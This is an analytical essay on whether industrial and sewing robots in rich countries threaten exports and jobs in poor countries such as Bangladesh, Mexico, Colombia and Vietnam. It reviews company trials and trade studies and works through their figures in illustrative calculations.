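Aitu trained its robots on about 100,000 hours of sewing data, and they now grip ordinary fabrics successfully 93–99% of the time. In trials at the clothing manufacturer Chenfeng, they sewed shirt collars, cuffs, patch pockets, buttonholes and buttons. They succeeded 90–96% of the time and were 40–96% as efficient as a worker, depending on the task. They still have difficulty with mesh, folded edges and three-dimensional seams.

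Most of these figures probably come from Aitu, but a customer supports the speed figure. Wang Pengyu, a director at the fashion company Peacebird, also told 朱 and colleagues that each robot is 50–70% as efficient as a worker and that the quality of its work is more consistent. Peacebird has eight of the robots, which pick up pieces of cloth marked with red dots, place them on an automatic sewing machine and wait for it to finish before fetching the next piece. Zhang expects them to speed up once they can fetch one piece while the machine sews another.

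Even robots with a high success rate can need frequent human help. Aitu's robots separate layers of fabric correctly 97% of the time for a single product and type of cloth, so they fail about once in 33 attempts. A cuff takes 90 seconds. If each cuff involved one such attempt, a robot would need help about every 50 minutes, and a technician with ten robots would get a call about every five minutes. The assumption of ten robots per technician may therefore be too optimistic.

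Peacebird uses the robots only for its simplest category of operations, which makes up just over 70% of sewing work. Harder operations, such as attaching zips, make up the rest. Even if robots could do all of the simplest operations, they would fall well short of the 95% that the North had to automate in the garment example.

A shirt line at the manufacturer Sunrise comes closer to a fully automated factory. With seven Ainis and automatic cutting and delivery equipment, it needs 12 workers instead of 40 and can make 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. The Ainis can't account for the full reduction of 28 workers, because even at 96% of a worker's speed, seven machines running 20 hours a day would do the work of about 17 people on eight-hour shifts.

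Each shirt takes about 6 minutes of labour from the 12 remaining workers if 12 is the total for the day, or about 14 minutes if 12 are present at any time. At American factory pay, that labour would cost $3 to $7 a shirt. In Bangladesh, $3 pays for more than four hours of work at the minimum wage.

### The Adidas Speedfactories

Adidas tried to make shoes near its customers before robots could do this much. It began production at a highly automated "Speedfactory" in Ansbach, Germany, in 2016 and opened another near Atlanta in 2017, according to The Business of Fashion. It wanted to deliver new styles faster and avoid rising Asian wages and shipping costs. Adidas had planned a global network of such factories but closed both, The Express Tribune reported.

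The company hoped that the Atlanta factory would make half a million pairs of shoes and create around 160 jobs, according to Fortune (2016). If half a million was a yearly figure and each employee worked 2,000 hours a year, each pair would have taken about 38 minutes of work. Some employees may not have worked on the production line, but the factory would still have needed a good deal of labour at American wages.

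In November 2019 adidas (2019) announced that both factories would stop production by April 2020 and that two of its Asian suppliers would start using the factories' methods. The suppliers were in Vietnam and China, according to SouthGATV's *Adidas is closing hi-tech sneaker factories in Germany and the US*. A spokesperson said that more than 90% of Adidas products came from Asia, so it made sense to produce where the expertise and suppliers were. The Business of Fashion reports that the factories had been expensive and their technology hard to extend to other products.

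One failure in 2019 is weak evidence about what today's robots can do. But the case shows that a company can develop automation in a rich country and then use it in a poorer one. Adidas moved its new methods to the places where it already made its shoes.

### Humanoid robots in factories

Since 2019 many companies have bet on robots that AI controls and that can learn several jobs, often with a roughly human shape so that they fit into workplaces built for people. Their production targets are large:

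- The robot maker UBTECH opened a factory in September 2026 that aims to build more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).
- Aitu plans to reach a capacity of 10,000 a year after it adds a second production line in 2027.
- The Chinese government wants the country to be able to deploy such robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026.
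- Executives at another Chinese maker, Agibot, predicted in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that robots of this kind would move into large-scale commercial use during the year.

Reports from individual factories describe much smaller numbers. Besides the Ainis at Peacebird and Sunrise, eight Agibot robots helped inspect tablet computers at a factory in Nanchang in a six-day trial. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes Audi's test of humanoids that sort car parts as a proof of concept. Aitu has begun exporting Ainis to Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan, but Jack Technology warned investors in October 2026 that robots still brought in a very small share of its revenue and profit. For comparison, Chinese factories already use about 2 million conventional industrial robots.

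Speed varies with the task. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW logistics executive as saying that the humanoids that move parts at the company's South Carolina plant are "still slower than humans". A robot can be faster on a simpler job with rigid parts. People's Daily reports that the G2 robot taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker takes about 18. In another trial, according to its maker, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds.

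Humanoids for industrial work usually cost at least 500,000 to 600,000 yuan ($73,000 to $87,000). On the same assumptions as for the Aini, an $80,000 robot would cost about $5.35 an hour in China. If it tapped holes as fast as the G2, it would do an hour's worth of human work for about $3.80, only slightly more than a migrant worker's hourly pay.

A machine simpler than a humanoid might do the job for less, though. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, said that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs. Humanoids are most likely to be worth their price in factories that change tasks often, but they are also least reliable there.

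### Would factories move all at once?

In the garment example, automating the last few tasks made the difference between producing in the South and producing in the North. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, predict a similar jump for whole industries. They score robots from 0 to 1 on dexterity, reliability, the ability to learn new tasks, and the combined use of touch and vision. As the scores rise, labour costs matter less to a firm that is choosing where to build:

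weight of labour costs = initial weight × (1 − dexterity × reliability × h)

Here h, also between 0 and 1, combines the scores for learning and for touch and vision. Fang and his co-authors argue that production relocates abruptly once labour costs matter less than nearness to customers.

That doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose a firm chooses the site with the lower weighted total, giving labour costs a weight of 60 and distance from customers a weight of 40. A Northern site scores 10 for labour costs and 1 for distance, while a Southern site scores 1 and 5. The North's total is 640 and the South's is 260, so the firm chooses the South. If better robots cut the weight of labour costs to 40, the totals become 440 and 240, and the firm still chooses the South. It switches to the North only when that weight falls below about 18. The switching point also differs between products, as it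 did between types of garment, so a whole industry could still move gradually.

The model includes two other ways production could relocate. If robots can switch products quickly, small production runs become profitable, and many local factories could replace a few large ones. If factories need no people on site, firms could build them anywhere with enough energy.

Fang and colleagues call the abrupt shift a conjecture and their thresholds order-of-magnitude estimates, and they leave testing to future work. All three are affiliated with a robotics company. They estimate that consumer electronics will cross its threshold in five to eight years, when robots' dexterity score rises from 0.70 to about 0.92. They open with the example of Bangladeshi garment factories but don't estimate a threshold or date for clothing.

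Their arithmetic on reliability is more solid. If a production line has 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole line completes a cycle without a failure only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. At the 97% that Aitu reports for separating fabric, it would fall to 22%. Robots can therefore be very good at single tasks long before a factory can do without workers.

### Which industries have crossed the line

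Robots are already cheaper than people, even at Chinese wages, for many repetitive jobs with rigid parts, such as welding car bodies and placing components on circuit boards. Robots and people are closer in cost for the final assembly of electronics. According to Fang and colleagues, a smartphone takes 70 to 80 assembly steps, and people still do 50 to 55 of them, including fitting flexible cables, soft batteries and rubber seals.

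Robots are close to undercutting workers on simple sewing operations in China, but not in Vietnam, and they are much further from it in Bangladesh. They don't yet undercut workers on complete garments anywhere. Lou expects companies to spend the years to 2028 proving that robots can do individual operations, and to begin coordinating them across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. Zhang thinks machines will be able to do most of the work in a clothing factory in about ten years. Both men sell robots, but their timetable is not absurd. If the Aini reached human speed and its price fell by 20% a year, its labour would take eight years to become as cheap as a worker on Bangladesh's current minimum wage. It would take longer to learn the hardest tasks if progress on those is slower.

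Some factories will buy robots even while workers are cheaper, because they can't hire enough people. Chinese clothing firms are short of 20–30% of the staff they need, and Zhang told 叶 that he hopes robots will stop the industry from moving to South-East Asia. At today's prices, robots would do little to close the cost gap between China and Bangladesh. They are more likely to keep orders in China by filling jobs that young people there no longer want.

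## Whether robots in rich countries have cut imports from poor ones

Rich countries have used robots to weld cars and assemble electronics for decades, so if robots reduce imports from poor countries, the effect should be visible in those industries' trade by now. The broadest study found that when rich countries added robots to an industry, they imported more from poor countries in that industry, and their exports to those countries rose even more. Other studies found that production moved back to rich countries. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

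### How robots can raise imports

In the model of Artuc and colleagues, robots can either raise or lower a Northern firm's imports of parts. Suppose a Northern factory builds 1,000 machines a year with $100 of Southern parts in each, so it imports $100,000 of parts. Robots cut its costs, so it lowers its price and sells 1,300 machines. If robots also let it make a tenth of the parts itself, it imports $90 of parts per machine, or $117,000 a year. If it makes three-tenths of them itself, its imports fall to $91,000. Its imports rise as long as it makes less than 23% of the parts itself.

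The two effects apply to different Southern firms. Those that sell finished machines face a cheaper Northern rival, while those that sell parts may sell more to that rival. *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains* (2026) notes that firms might also bring home unautomated tasks that complement the automated ones, for instance because it is convenient to do both in the same place.

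### The test by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers

Artuc and colleagues tested this on trade between 26 mostly rich countries and 181 countries outside the OECD from 1995 to 2015, in 16 industries. They compared industries within the same pair of countries in the same year. For example, if Germany's car industry gained more robots than its food industry, did Germany's trade with India grow faster in cars and car parts than in food?

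A simple comparison of this kind can mislead, because trade may also affect robots. A firm that faces cheap imports might automate to survive, or might stop investing. Artuc and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which predicts how many robots an industry will have from things that its trade is unlikely to influence. They multiplied three numbers:

- The country's income per head at the start of the period, which stands in for labour costs.
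- The share of the industry's working hours in jobs that robots could partly do, such as welding, based on the American census of 1980.
- The number of robots in the world that year, which stands in for their falling price.

The product is large for Danish carmakers in 2015 and small for Romanian farms in 1995. Artuc and colleagues then asked how trade varied with the robots that this product predicts. For a 10% rise in robot density, they found:

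| | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from less developed countries | +1.5% | +6.1% |
| Exports to those countries | +4.1% | +11.8% |
| "Net imports" | −2.6% | −5.7% |

Artuc and colleagues repeated the instrument-based figures in a 2020 version. The abstract of their 2023 article in the *Journal of International Economics* gives the same directions of effect, without percentages.

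"Net imports" here means imports divided by exports, not imports minus exports. The difference matters for goods that rich countries mostly import. If a country imports $100 million of clothes and exports $20 million, the estimates imply that imports rise to $106.1 million and exports to $22.4 million. The ratio falls, but the gap grows from $80 million to $83.7 million. The dollar gap shrinks only if imports are less than about twice exports.

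The 10% rise applies to the number of robots per million hours worked plus one. Artuc and colleagues added the one to keep industries without robots in the sample. In an industry with 19 robots per million hours, a 10% rise in this measure means two more robots, which is close to 10%. In an industry with one robot per million hours, it means 0.2 more, or 20%. So where robots are rare, 10% more of them would change trade by much less than the table suggests.

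The direction of the result is robust. The effect is similar before and after the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and stronger without the three industries that use the most robots (cars, metal, and rubber and plastics). Imports of parts rose much more than imports of other goods, as the model predicts. Robots raised imports from the richer non-OECD countries at least as much as exports to them, so exports grew more than imports only in trade with poor and middle-income countries.

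The size of the effect is less certain, partly because using the instrument makes the estimated rise in imports four times as large. In *Robots, Offshoring, and Welfare* (2022), Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues compared 331 American occupations and found that the jobs robots can do also tend to be easy to move abroad. Between 1995 and 2015, better communications would have led rich countries to offshore many of these jobs even without robots, so the instrument could wrongly attribute some of the resulting imports to robots. Artuc and colleagues got similar results when they instead predicted each industry's robots from those in countries with similar incomes, but those countries were offshoring the same kinds of work.

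### Simulated wages and incomes

A comparison between industries can't show what robots do to a whole country. If German carmakers import more because they have drawn workers and customers away from other German industries, those industries may import less. To estimate the overall effect, Artuc and colleagues put figures into their model and simulated a fall in the price of robots.

The simulation has a typical robot-using rich country, a typical Southern country, and a group of other, mostly rich countries. Their starting wages are 39.5, 5.7 and 26.7, roughly their income per head in thousands of dollars. The price of a robot that can replace one worker falls from 59 to 5. Robots can do at most half the tasks in industries such as cars, electronics and machinery, and none in other industries.

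With these values, the formula for the share of tasks that robots perform gives the following results, if wages stay at their starting levels:

| Cost of a robot | Share of tasks, North | Share of tasks, South |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1% | 0% |
| 30 | 46% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% |

The North therefore automates long before the South. As the North automates, its exports to the South grow. The South sells fewer finished goods in the automated industries but more parts, and its total exports rise.

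Northern wages fall at first, because workers who lose their jobs to robots have to find work in other industries. Wages later rise above their starting level, because the automated industries keep growing and half of their tasks still need people. Northern real income rises throughout, since goods become cheaper and residents own the robots. In the South, wages and real income tend to rise too, partly because imports are cheaper. All these changes are modest. Even when robots become 90% cheaper, real wages in each of the three economies stay between 2% below and 4% above where they began.

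The South gains from Northern robots through trade, so it gains more if trade costs fall to zero and less if they double. The tariffs Liu worries about would therefore reduce what poor countries can gain.

The simulation is a weak test of the pessimists' case, though, because its assumptions largely rule that case out. In the garment example, the North had to automate 83% to 95% of the work before Southern factories lost their cost advantage. In the simulation, robots can do at most half the work. Artuc and colleagues got the same pattern when they raised the limit to 80%, but that is still below 83%. They also assume that robots can't be used in textiles at all. Their typical Southern country is an average of seven economies, including China, Mexico and Taiwan, which sell a lot of parts to Northern factories, whereas Bangladesh sells mostly finished clothes.

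### Latin American rivals and suppliers

A Brazilian firm that makes upholstery fabric might lose orders when German textile mills buy robots but gain orders when German carmakers do. Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023), in *North-South Trade*, separated these effects. They used customs records for exporters in Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay to compare what each firm sold to OECD countries in 2001 and 2007.

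For each product, they calculated how many robots its buyers used:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the product's sales to that industry × robots in that industry)

If carmakers buy 40% of a fabric and use 10 robots per unit of output, while clothing factories buy 60% and use one, the fabric's exposure is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The shares come from detailed American data for 1997, before the robots in question arrived, so robots can't have influenced them.

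Their estimates imply these changes in exports when robots increase by 10%:

| Where robots increase | Firms that exported in both years | Including firms that started or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter's own industry | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| Other industries that buy the product | +2.4% | +2.2% |
| All industries that buy the product | +1.7% | +1.8% |

The gains are clearly statistically significant, but the loss in the exporter's own industry is barely significant in the first column and not significant in the second.

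That 0.4% loss can be consistent with Artuc and colleagues' finding that robots raised imports within the same industry. Baur and colleagues hold constant how much of each product the destination imports from everywhere, so their figure mainly shows how Latin American firms did compared with other foreign suppliers. Suppose robots led Germany to import 6% more car parts in total. Baur and colleagues estimate that a rise of that size goes with about 4% more car parts from a typical Latin American exporter, and the 0.4% would be subtracted from that gain. If robots instead reduced Germany's total imports, most of the damage to Latin America wouldn't appear in the 0.4%.

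The four countries also exported very different goods. Cars, other vehicles and electronics made up 61% of Mexico's exports in 2001, but less than 1% of Peru's and Uruguay's. A country gains from robots along the value chain only if it makes something that automated factories abroad buy. A country that sells finished shirts to shops has no such customers, so robots abroad affect it only through competition with direct rivals.

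### Evidence that production came home

Krenz, Prettner and Strulik looked for reshoring in data on what each industry buys from every other industry at home and abroad. A summary on the World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019) page defines reshoring as the return of production that had earlier moved abroad. What they actually measure is the yearly change in a ratio:

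reshoring = (domestic inputs ÷ foreign inputs this year) − (domestic inputs ÷ foreign inputs last year)

*Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers* (2021) found that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring in manufacturing. Its measure of reshoring counts negative values as zero. An earlier version by Krenz and colleagues, which used robots in similar countries as an instrumental variable, estimated the effect at 2.5%.

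These percentages are of reshoring, not of production. If the ratio would otherwise have risen by 0.1 in a year, a 3.5% increase in reshoring means it rises by 0.1035. An increase of one robot per 1,000 workers is also fairly large, since Germany has only about 45 per 1,000 manufacturing workers.

The measure can also show reshoring when no production has come back. Suppose an industry buys $60 million of inputs at home and $30 million abroad, and a year later buys $90 million at home and $36 million abroad. The ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, although the industry imports more than before. Krenz and colleagues also have a narrower measure that excludes such cases by requiring domestic inputs to rise while foreign inputs fall, or the reverse. But both versions count falls as zero, so they can overstate reshoring when the ratio fluctuates. If the ratio goes from 2 to 2.2, back to 2 and up to 2.2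 again, the measure records reshoring twice, although the ratio has risen by only 0.2 overall.

Nguyen, in *Automation Adoption and Reshoring* (2024), points out that the formula covers only inputs, so it misses finished goods assembled abroad, which are most of what Bangladesh exports. Nguyen's alternative compares the domestic and foreign value in finished goods and allows reshoring to be negative. Across about 60 countries from 2008 to 2019, it gives the opposite result, with less reshoring in countries that adopted more automation. But services drive this result, and the measure of automation includes computers and communication equipment, which make it easier to manage suppliers abroad. Nguyen also accepts that the link may not be causal. The result is better evidence that the choice of measure matters than that robots send work abroad.

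Bonfiglioli and colleagues provide stronger evidence that robots can replace foreign inputs. They measured offshoring as the share of an American industry's inputs that came from abroad, and automation as the value of the robots it imported. Across 66 industries from 1997 to 2018, the foreign share fell faster in those that increased their robot imports faster.

They then compared 722 local areas, using robot exports to eleven European countries as an instrument. A surge in those exports probably meant that robots had become better or cheaper, for reasons that had little to do with conditions in an American town. Their estimates imply that in an area with average growth in robot imports, robots lowered the foreign share of inputs by about 0.6 percentage points a decade. The average share was 4.8%, so the fall is noticeable but leaves most offshoring in place.

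The foreign share includes inputs from Canada, Germany and Japan as well as from poor countries. It can also fall while imports grow, if domestic purchases grow faster. The results therefore show that robots made American industry less dependent on foreign inputs, but not that it bought less from poor countries.

### Spanish firms and hearing aids

Stapleton and Webb (2020) used data on individual Spanish firms, which show more directly what happens after a factory buys robots. According to Baur and colleagues' summary, robots had no effect on offshoring by firms that already bought from low-income countries, but led other firms to start buying there. They report no clear effect on the total value of imports from developing countries, whereas Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe the effect on imports as positive. By either account, Spanish firms didn't use robots to move work back to Spain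 on a large scale.

But firms with robots also take business from firms without them. Other research on Spain, by Koch and colleagues, found that firms with robots added jobs while their rivals lost them. The same could happen with imports. If one firm's imports rise from $10 million to $12 million after it automates, and two rivals' imports each fall from $10 million to $8.5 million, the country imports $1 million less. The Spanish research is therefore good evidence of how firms use robots, but weak evidence of what happens to a country's total imports.

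The hearing aid industry switched to 3D printing, which can make a custom-shaped shell directly from a digital model. Nguyen reports that Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) found that exports of hearing aids rose by about 80% after the switch, although some people had expected 3D printers to let every country make its own products.

That fits the argument that economies of scale can keep trade going without a labour-cost gap. Hearing aids are also unusually easy to trade, because they weigh a few grams and sell for hundreds of dollars. A sofa maker with the same technology might well move closer to its customers. The 80% figure covers exports from all countries, so it doesn't show that poor countries sold more.

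### Why the answers differ

One industry can produce most of these findings at once. Take the industry from the reshoring example, assume that all its foreign inputs come from the South, and suppose that its exports to the South grow from $20 million to $25 million:

| Measure | Before robots | After robots | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from the South | $30m | $36m | Trade grows |
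| Imports minus exports | $10m | $11m | Net imports rise |
| Imports divided by exports | 1.5 | 1.44 | "Net imports" fall |
| Foreign share of inputs | 33% | 29% | Offshoring falls |
| Domestic inputs divided by foreign inputs | 2 | 2.5 | Production comes home |

Southern suppliers have gained $6 million in orders, although three of the five measures suggest a retreat from trade. *Robotization, Multinational Production and Country Welfare* (*World Economy*, 2026) reports a similar finding. Countries with more robots tended to have more production abroad by their own multinationals and more production at home by foreign ones. They were also more likely to reshore, but the study defines reshoring as domestic production growing faster than production abroad, so a country can reshore while its firms open new factories overseas.

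For a poor country's exporters, the value of orders matters more than their share of a Northern industry's purchases. On average, rich countries bought more from poor ones as they automated, so the evidence from these robots leans against the pessimists. But some exporters lost business. Studies of exporting regions in Mexico, for example, found that American robots reduced exports and employment there. The regressions of Artuc and colleagues don't cover Mexico's exports to the United States, because Mexico belongs to the OECD.

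The comparison also depends on what would have happened without robots. Imports from China and other poor countries grew rapidly in this period for many reasons, so an exporter in one of these countries could lose some sales to robots and still sell more each year. Researchers try to remove this growth from their estimates by comparing industries with one another, but they cannot remove it completely.

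### From industrial robots to more general machines

Artuc and colleagues suggest in the 2020 version of their paper that their findings probably apply to software and other machines that can replace workers. That is plausible for machines that, like the robots in their data, take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. Those robots were concentrated in a few industries and mostly welded, painted, assembled and moved rigid objects. Northern factories that used them still needed parts that Southern workers could make more cheaply.

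The model of Bonfiglioli and colleagues shows how the effect could reverse. Suppose a task costs $25 if a Northern worker does it, $5 if a robot does it and $2 if a Southern worker does it. Firms will use robots to replace Northern workers in tasks they can't move abroad, but leave the offshored tasks in the South. Northern industry becomes more productive and imports more from the South, so demand for Southern work grows and Southern wages rise. Once robots cost less than Southern workers, because robots have become cheaper or Southern wages have risen, firms start to automate the offshored tasks too, and imports fall.

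Data from before that point can't show how large the reversal would be. In the garment example, automating the first 80% of the work moved no production. A researcher who studied only those years would conclude that robots don't threaten Southern garment exports, but automating the next 15% would threaten them.

Most of the evidence comes from well before robots could handle cloth. Artuc and colleagues' data end in 2015, and Baur and colleagues' in 2007. Even *Global Production Automation and China's Export Adjustment* (2026), a study of how foreign robots affect Chinese exports, uses customs data from 2010 to 2016. The fall in the foreign share of American inputs may mean that robots had already become the cheaper option for some offshored tasks. For sewing in Bangladesh, robots still cost several times as much as a worker, so the pessimists' prediction hasn't yet been tested in the clothing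 trade.

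## What has happened to countries that export labour-intensive goods

A poor country can lose from automation even while its exports grow, if it loses its place in some industries or needs fewer workers to make what it sells. Poor countries specialise less in labour-intensive goods than they did in the 1980s, though it isn't clear how much of this is due to robots. In Mexico, Colombia and Brazil, some workers appear to have lost jobs or pay because of robots installed abroad. In Vietnam, employment grew faster where local factories installed more robots, but low-skilled workers lost out.

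### Skills and exports since 1980

Heckscher and Ohlin's theory predicts that countries where few people have degrees will export goods that take a lot of low-skilled work. Kikuchi (2023), in *Automation and Comparative Advantage*, tested whether this still holds. He used exports from 58 countries in 397 manufacturing industries, at five-year intervals from 1980 to 2015, and estimated β for each year in this equation:

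log of exports = β × labour intensity of the industry × log of the country's low-skill abundance + controls

Labour intensity is the share of an industry's wages that goes to production workers. Low-skill abundance is the number of people aged 25 to 64 without a college education for each person with one. The controls account for differences in how much each pair of countries trades and how much each importer buys of certain goods. If β is positive, the theory holds.

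Take one country with 3 non-graduates per graduate and another with 30. Production workers earn 70% of the wages in one industry and 50% in the other. If the first country exports equal amounts of both goods to some market, β implies the following for the second country:

| Year | β | Exports of the labour-intensive good per $1 of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.74 | $2.23 |
| 1990 | 1.57 | $2.06 |
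| 2000 | 0.78 | $1.43 |
| 2005 | −0.31 | $0.87 |
| 2015 | −0.61 | $0.76 |

By 2005 the pattern had slightly reversed. The whole change came from cars and electronics, which use far more robots than other industries. In the remaining 334 industries, including clothing, having many low-skilled workers mattered as much as ever. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that poor countries have lost their advantage in making clothes. This fits the evidence that robots can't yet sew whole garments cheaply.

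### How automation could erase the pattern

In Kikuchi's explanation, machines take over low-skilled work and so reduce the disadvantage of countries where that work is expensive. Suppose an hour of it costs $20 in the North and $2 in the South, while a machine does the same work for $1 in either place. The table shows what an hour of production work costs when machines do part of it:

| | North | South | North ÷ South |
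|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate's work | $40.00 | $15.00 | 2.7 |
| Production work, 40% automated in both | $12.40 | $1.60 | 7.8 |
| Production work, 90% automated in both | $2.90 | $1.10 | 2.6 |
| Production work, 90% automated in the North and 40% in the South | $2.90 | $1.60 | 1.8 |

At 40% automation, production work costs nearly eight times as much in the North, but graduates' work costs only 2.7 times as much. The South therefore has a comparative advantage in goods that need mostly production work. At 90% automation in both places, the two ratios are almost equal and the advantage is gone. If only the North reaches 90%, the North has the advantage in those goods. These prices are hypothetical and fixed, but Kikuchi found the same pattern at these automation levels in a simulation where wages adjust.

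He then fitted a larger model to 38 countries and 18 industries. He inferred how many tasks machines could do in American industries from the share of wages that went to production workers, and scaled the estimate for other countries by their number of robots per worker. The model reproduced the fall in β. When he held automation at its 1990 level, β stayed about the same or rose.

Kikuchi's later work keeps the finding but changes the explanation. *Automation, Fragmentation, and Changes in Comparative Advantage* (2024) attributes the change to both automation and the splitting of production between countries, with automation the more important. His doctoral thesis, *Essays on Technology and Trade* (2025), concludes that automation can account for the change but offshoring can't. The 2026 abstract of *Does Skill Abundance Still Matter?* gives automation and lower trade costs as two key factors.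 The 2023 model held trade costs constant, so it couldn't measure their effect, and its simulation without automation probably overstates the effect of robots.

### Doubts about the timing

Conor Walsh, an economist who discussed the 2023 draft at a seminar, argued in his slides that robots should greatly change employment in the industries that use them before they change world trade. He read research by Acemoglu and Restrepo as showing that robots changed American wages by less than 1% between 2000 and 2010.

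Robots could transform trade in cars and electronics without much effect on national wages, because those industries employ a small share of American workers. But β had already fallen by more than half by 2000, when robots were much rarer. Levchenko and Zhang offer an explanation that doesn't involve robots. They found that in 72 countries over five decades, productivity grew fastest in the industries where a country had been furthest behind, which weakened comparative advantage in both rich and poor countries.

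Walsh thought the obvious rival explanation was the surge in China's exports after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. β fell most between 2000 and 2005. He suggested predicting countries' exports of cars and electronics from robots, Chinese exports in the same industries and changes in each country's own workforce, to see whether robots still helped explain exports after accounting for the other two.

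China could also distort the measurement. Kikuchi uses American figures for labour intensity in every country. If American computer firms employ many engineers and few production workers, computers count as skill-intensive. A Chinese factory that assembles them may employ mostly low-skilled workers, but in the regression China appears to export a skill-intensive good despite having few graduates. Kikuchi also gives more weight to countries that export more, so China's influence on the result grew with its exports. In his thesis he found no larger decline in countries and industries with more offshoring. This is evidence against the explanation if his measure of offshoring captures assembly work well.

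Even if robots weakened poor countries' specialisation, they may not have made those countries poorer. An early version, *Robots Steal Jobs from Heckscher-Ohlin* (2022), concluded that developing countries would have gained more from trade if rich ones hadn't automated. In the thesis model, automation raises welfare worldwide. Both can be true because cheaper goods can make up for smaller gains from trade. Some countries could still lose even if the world as a whole gains. Walsh added that every country has a comparative advantage in something, and that poor countries may welcome a move into more skilled industries. But that move would do little for a machine operator who couldn't get one of the new jobs.

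### American robots and Mexican jobs

Mexico is a good place to look for such losses because it sends about 80% of its exports to the United States. Many come from *maquiladoras*, factories that import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the product. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared employment between 1990 and 2015 in 1,805 local areas whose export factories competed with different numbers of American robots.

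If American carmakers add 10,000 robots and imports from Mexico equal 5% of the American industry's output, Faber counts 500 of the robots as competitors of Mexican workers. A town with a tenth of Mexico's car-industry export jobs gets 50 of them. If 25,000 people work in the town, its exposure is two robots per 1,000 workers.

Conditions in Mexico might have influenced how many robots American firms bought. Faber therefore used robots in nine European countries as an instrument, and replaced imports from Mexico with a general measure of how much each American industry relied on imported inputs.

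He found that one more competing robot per 1,000 workers reduced the growth of the employment rate by 0.58 percentage points a decade. In the town above, the employment rate would end the decade 1.16 points lower than without the robots. Average exposure was 0.3 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies a loss of 0.43 points over 25 years. That is about 270,000 jobs across Mexico, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States.

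Several details support Faber's explanation:

- The effect appeared only after 2000, when robots began to spread quickly.
- Low-educated machine operators in manufacturing suffered the largest losses.
- Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions.
- Areas with high exposure weren't already losing jobs between 1970 and 1990.
- The result survived controls for Chinese competition, computers and the tariff changes under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

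The national figure is less certain than the local one because Faber's method compares areas with one another, and so misses anything that affects them all, such as cheaper American goods. The 270,000 figure counts jobs that Mexico would otherwise have had, so it may include some that never existed.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also found that American robots hurt Mexico's exports but not its total employment. Using customs data for 2004 to 2014, they estimated that one more robot per 1,000 American workers reduces growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase was about half a robot per 1,000 workers, which implies a reduction of around 3%. Manufacturing employment fell in areas where robots could do many of the jobs, but rose elsewhere.

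The two studies may disagree about jobs because they measure exposure differently. Faber's measure depends on how many of an area's workers make exports. The other study's measure depends only on the mix of goods an area exports, so a town with one small exporter of car parts can score as high as a town full of them. American robots could barely affect total employment in the town with one small exporter, which makes an effect harder to detect.

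Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that robots in rich countries raised imports from poor ones, which may seem to conflict with these losses. But Faber points out that their result didn't hold when they looked only at the United States.

### Colombian pay and Brazilian factories

Colombia has few robots, so researchers can more easily isolate the effect of foreign ones. In *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) followed 2.9 million formally employed Colombian workers from 2009 to 2016. They compared workers in industries that had gained many robots in the United States with workers in industries that had gained few there.

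Kugler and colleagues estimate that workers in highly exposed industries earned less in total, by 1.4% of "cumulative relative earnings". This probably means 1.4% of one year's pay, or about five days' pay over the whole period. They measure earnings in multiples of a worker's starting annual pay, and their estimates are consistent with this reading. A loss of 1.4% of everything a worker earned would require a gap in exposure of about 7 robots per 1,000 workers, but average exposure was below 0.6.

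The exposed workers didn't spend fewer years in work. They changed jobs less often, and those who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided losses. Workers who moved to another part of the country lost more than those who stayed. Losses were clear in industries that exported finished goods, but not in those that exported parts.

The link to trade is the weak part of this evidence. Colombian exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining. Industrial robots are mostly used in factories, so it would be odd for their effect to appear mainly in these exports. Something else, such as a change in commodity prices, may have reduced them.

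In *Does automation lead to de-industrialization in emerging economies?* (2019), Henry Stemmler studied Brazil using a strategy similar to Faber's. According to Faber's summary, Stemmler found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment by reducing exports of finished goods. This and the Colombian result fit the evidence from Latin American exporters that countries do better selling parts to automated factories than selling finished goods that compete with what those factories make.

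### Robots in the exporters' own factories

Robots in an exporting country could replace its workers directly, but they could also help its factories win more orders. Vietnam had about 8 robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers in 2022, more than thirty times the 2010 density. Arias, César and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, compared Vietnamese districts between 2014 and 2020. They predicted each district's use of robots from its initial mix of industries and the worldwide spread of robots in those industries.

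One more robot per 1,000 workers raised a district's employment by 6–9% and average wages by 2–4%. Exports, imports, output per worker, and employment in services and construction also grew faster. The share of people in work didn't change, because skilled workers moved in from elsewhere.

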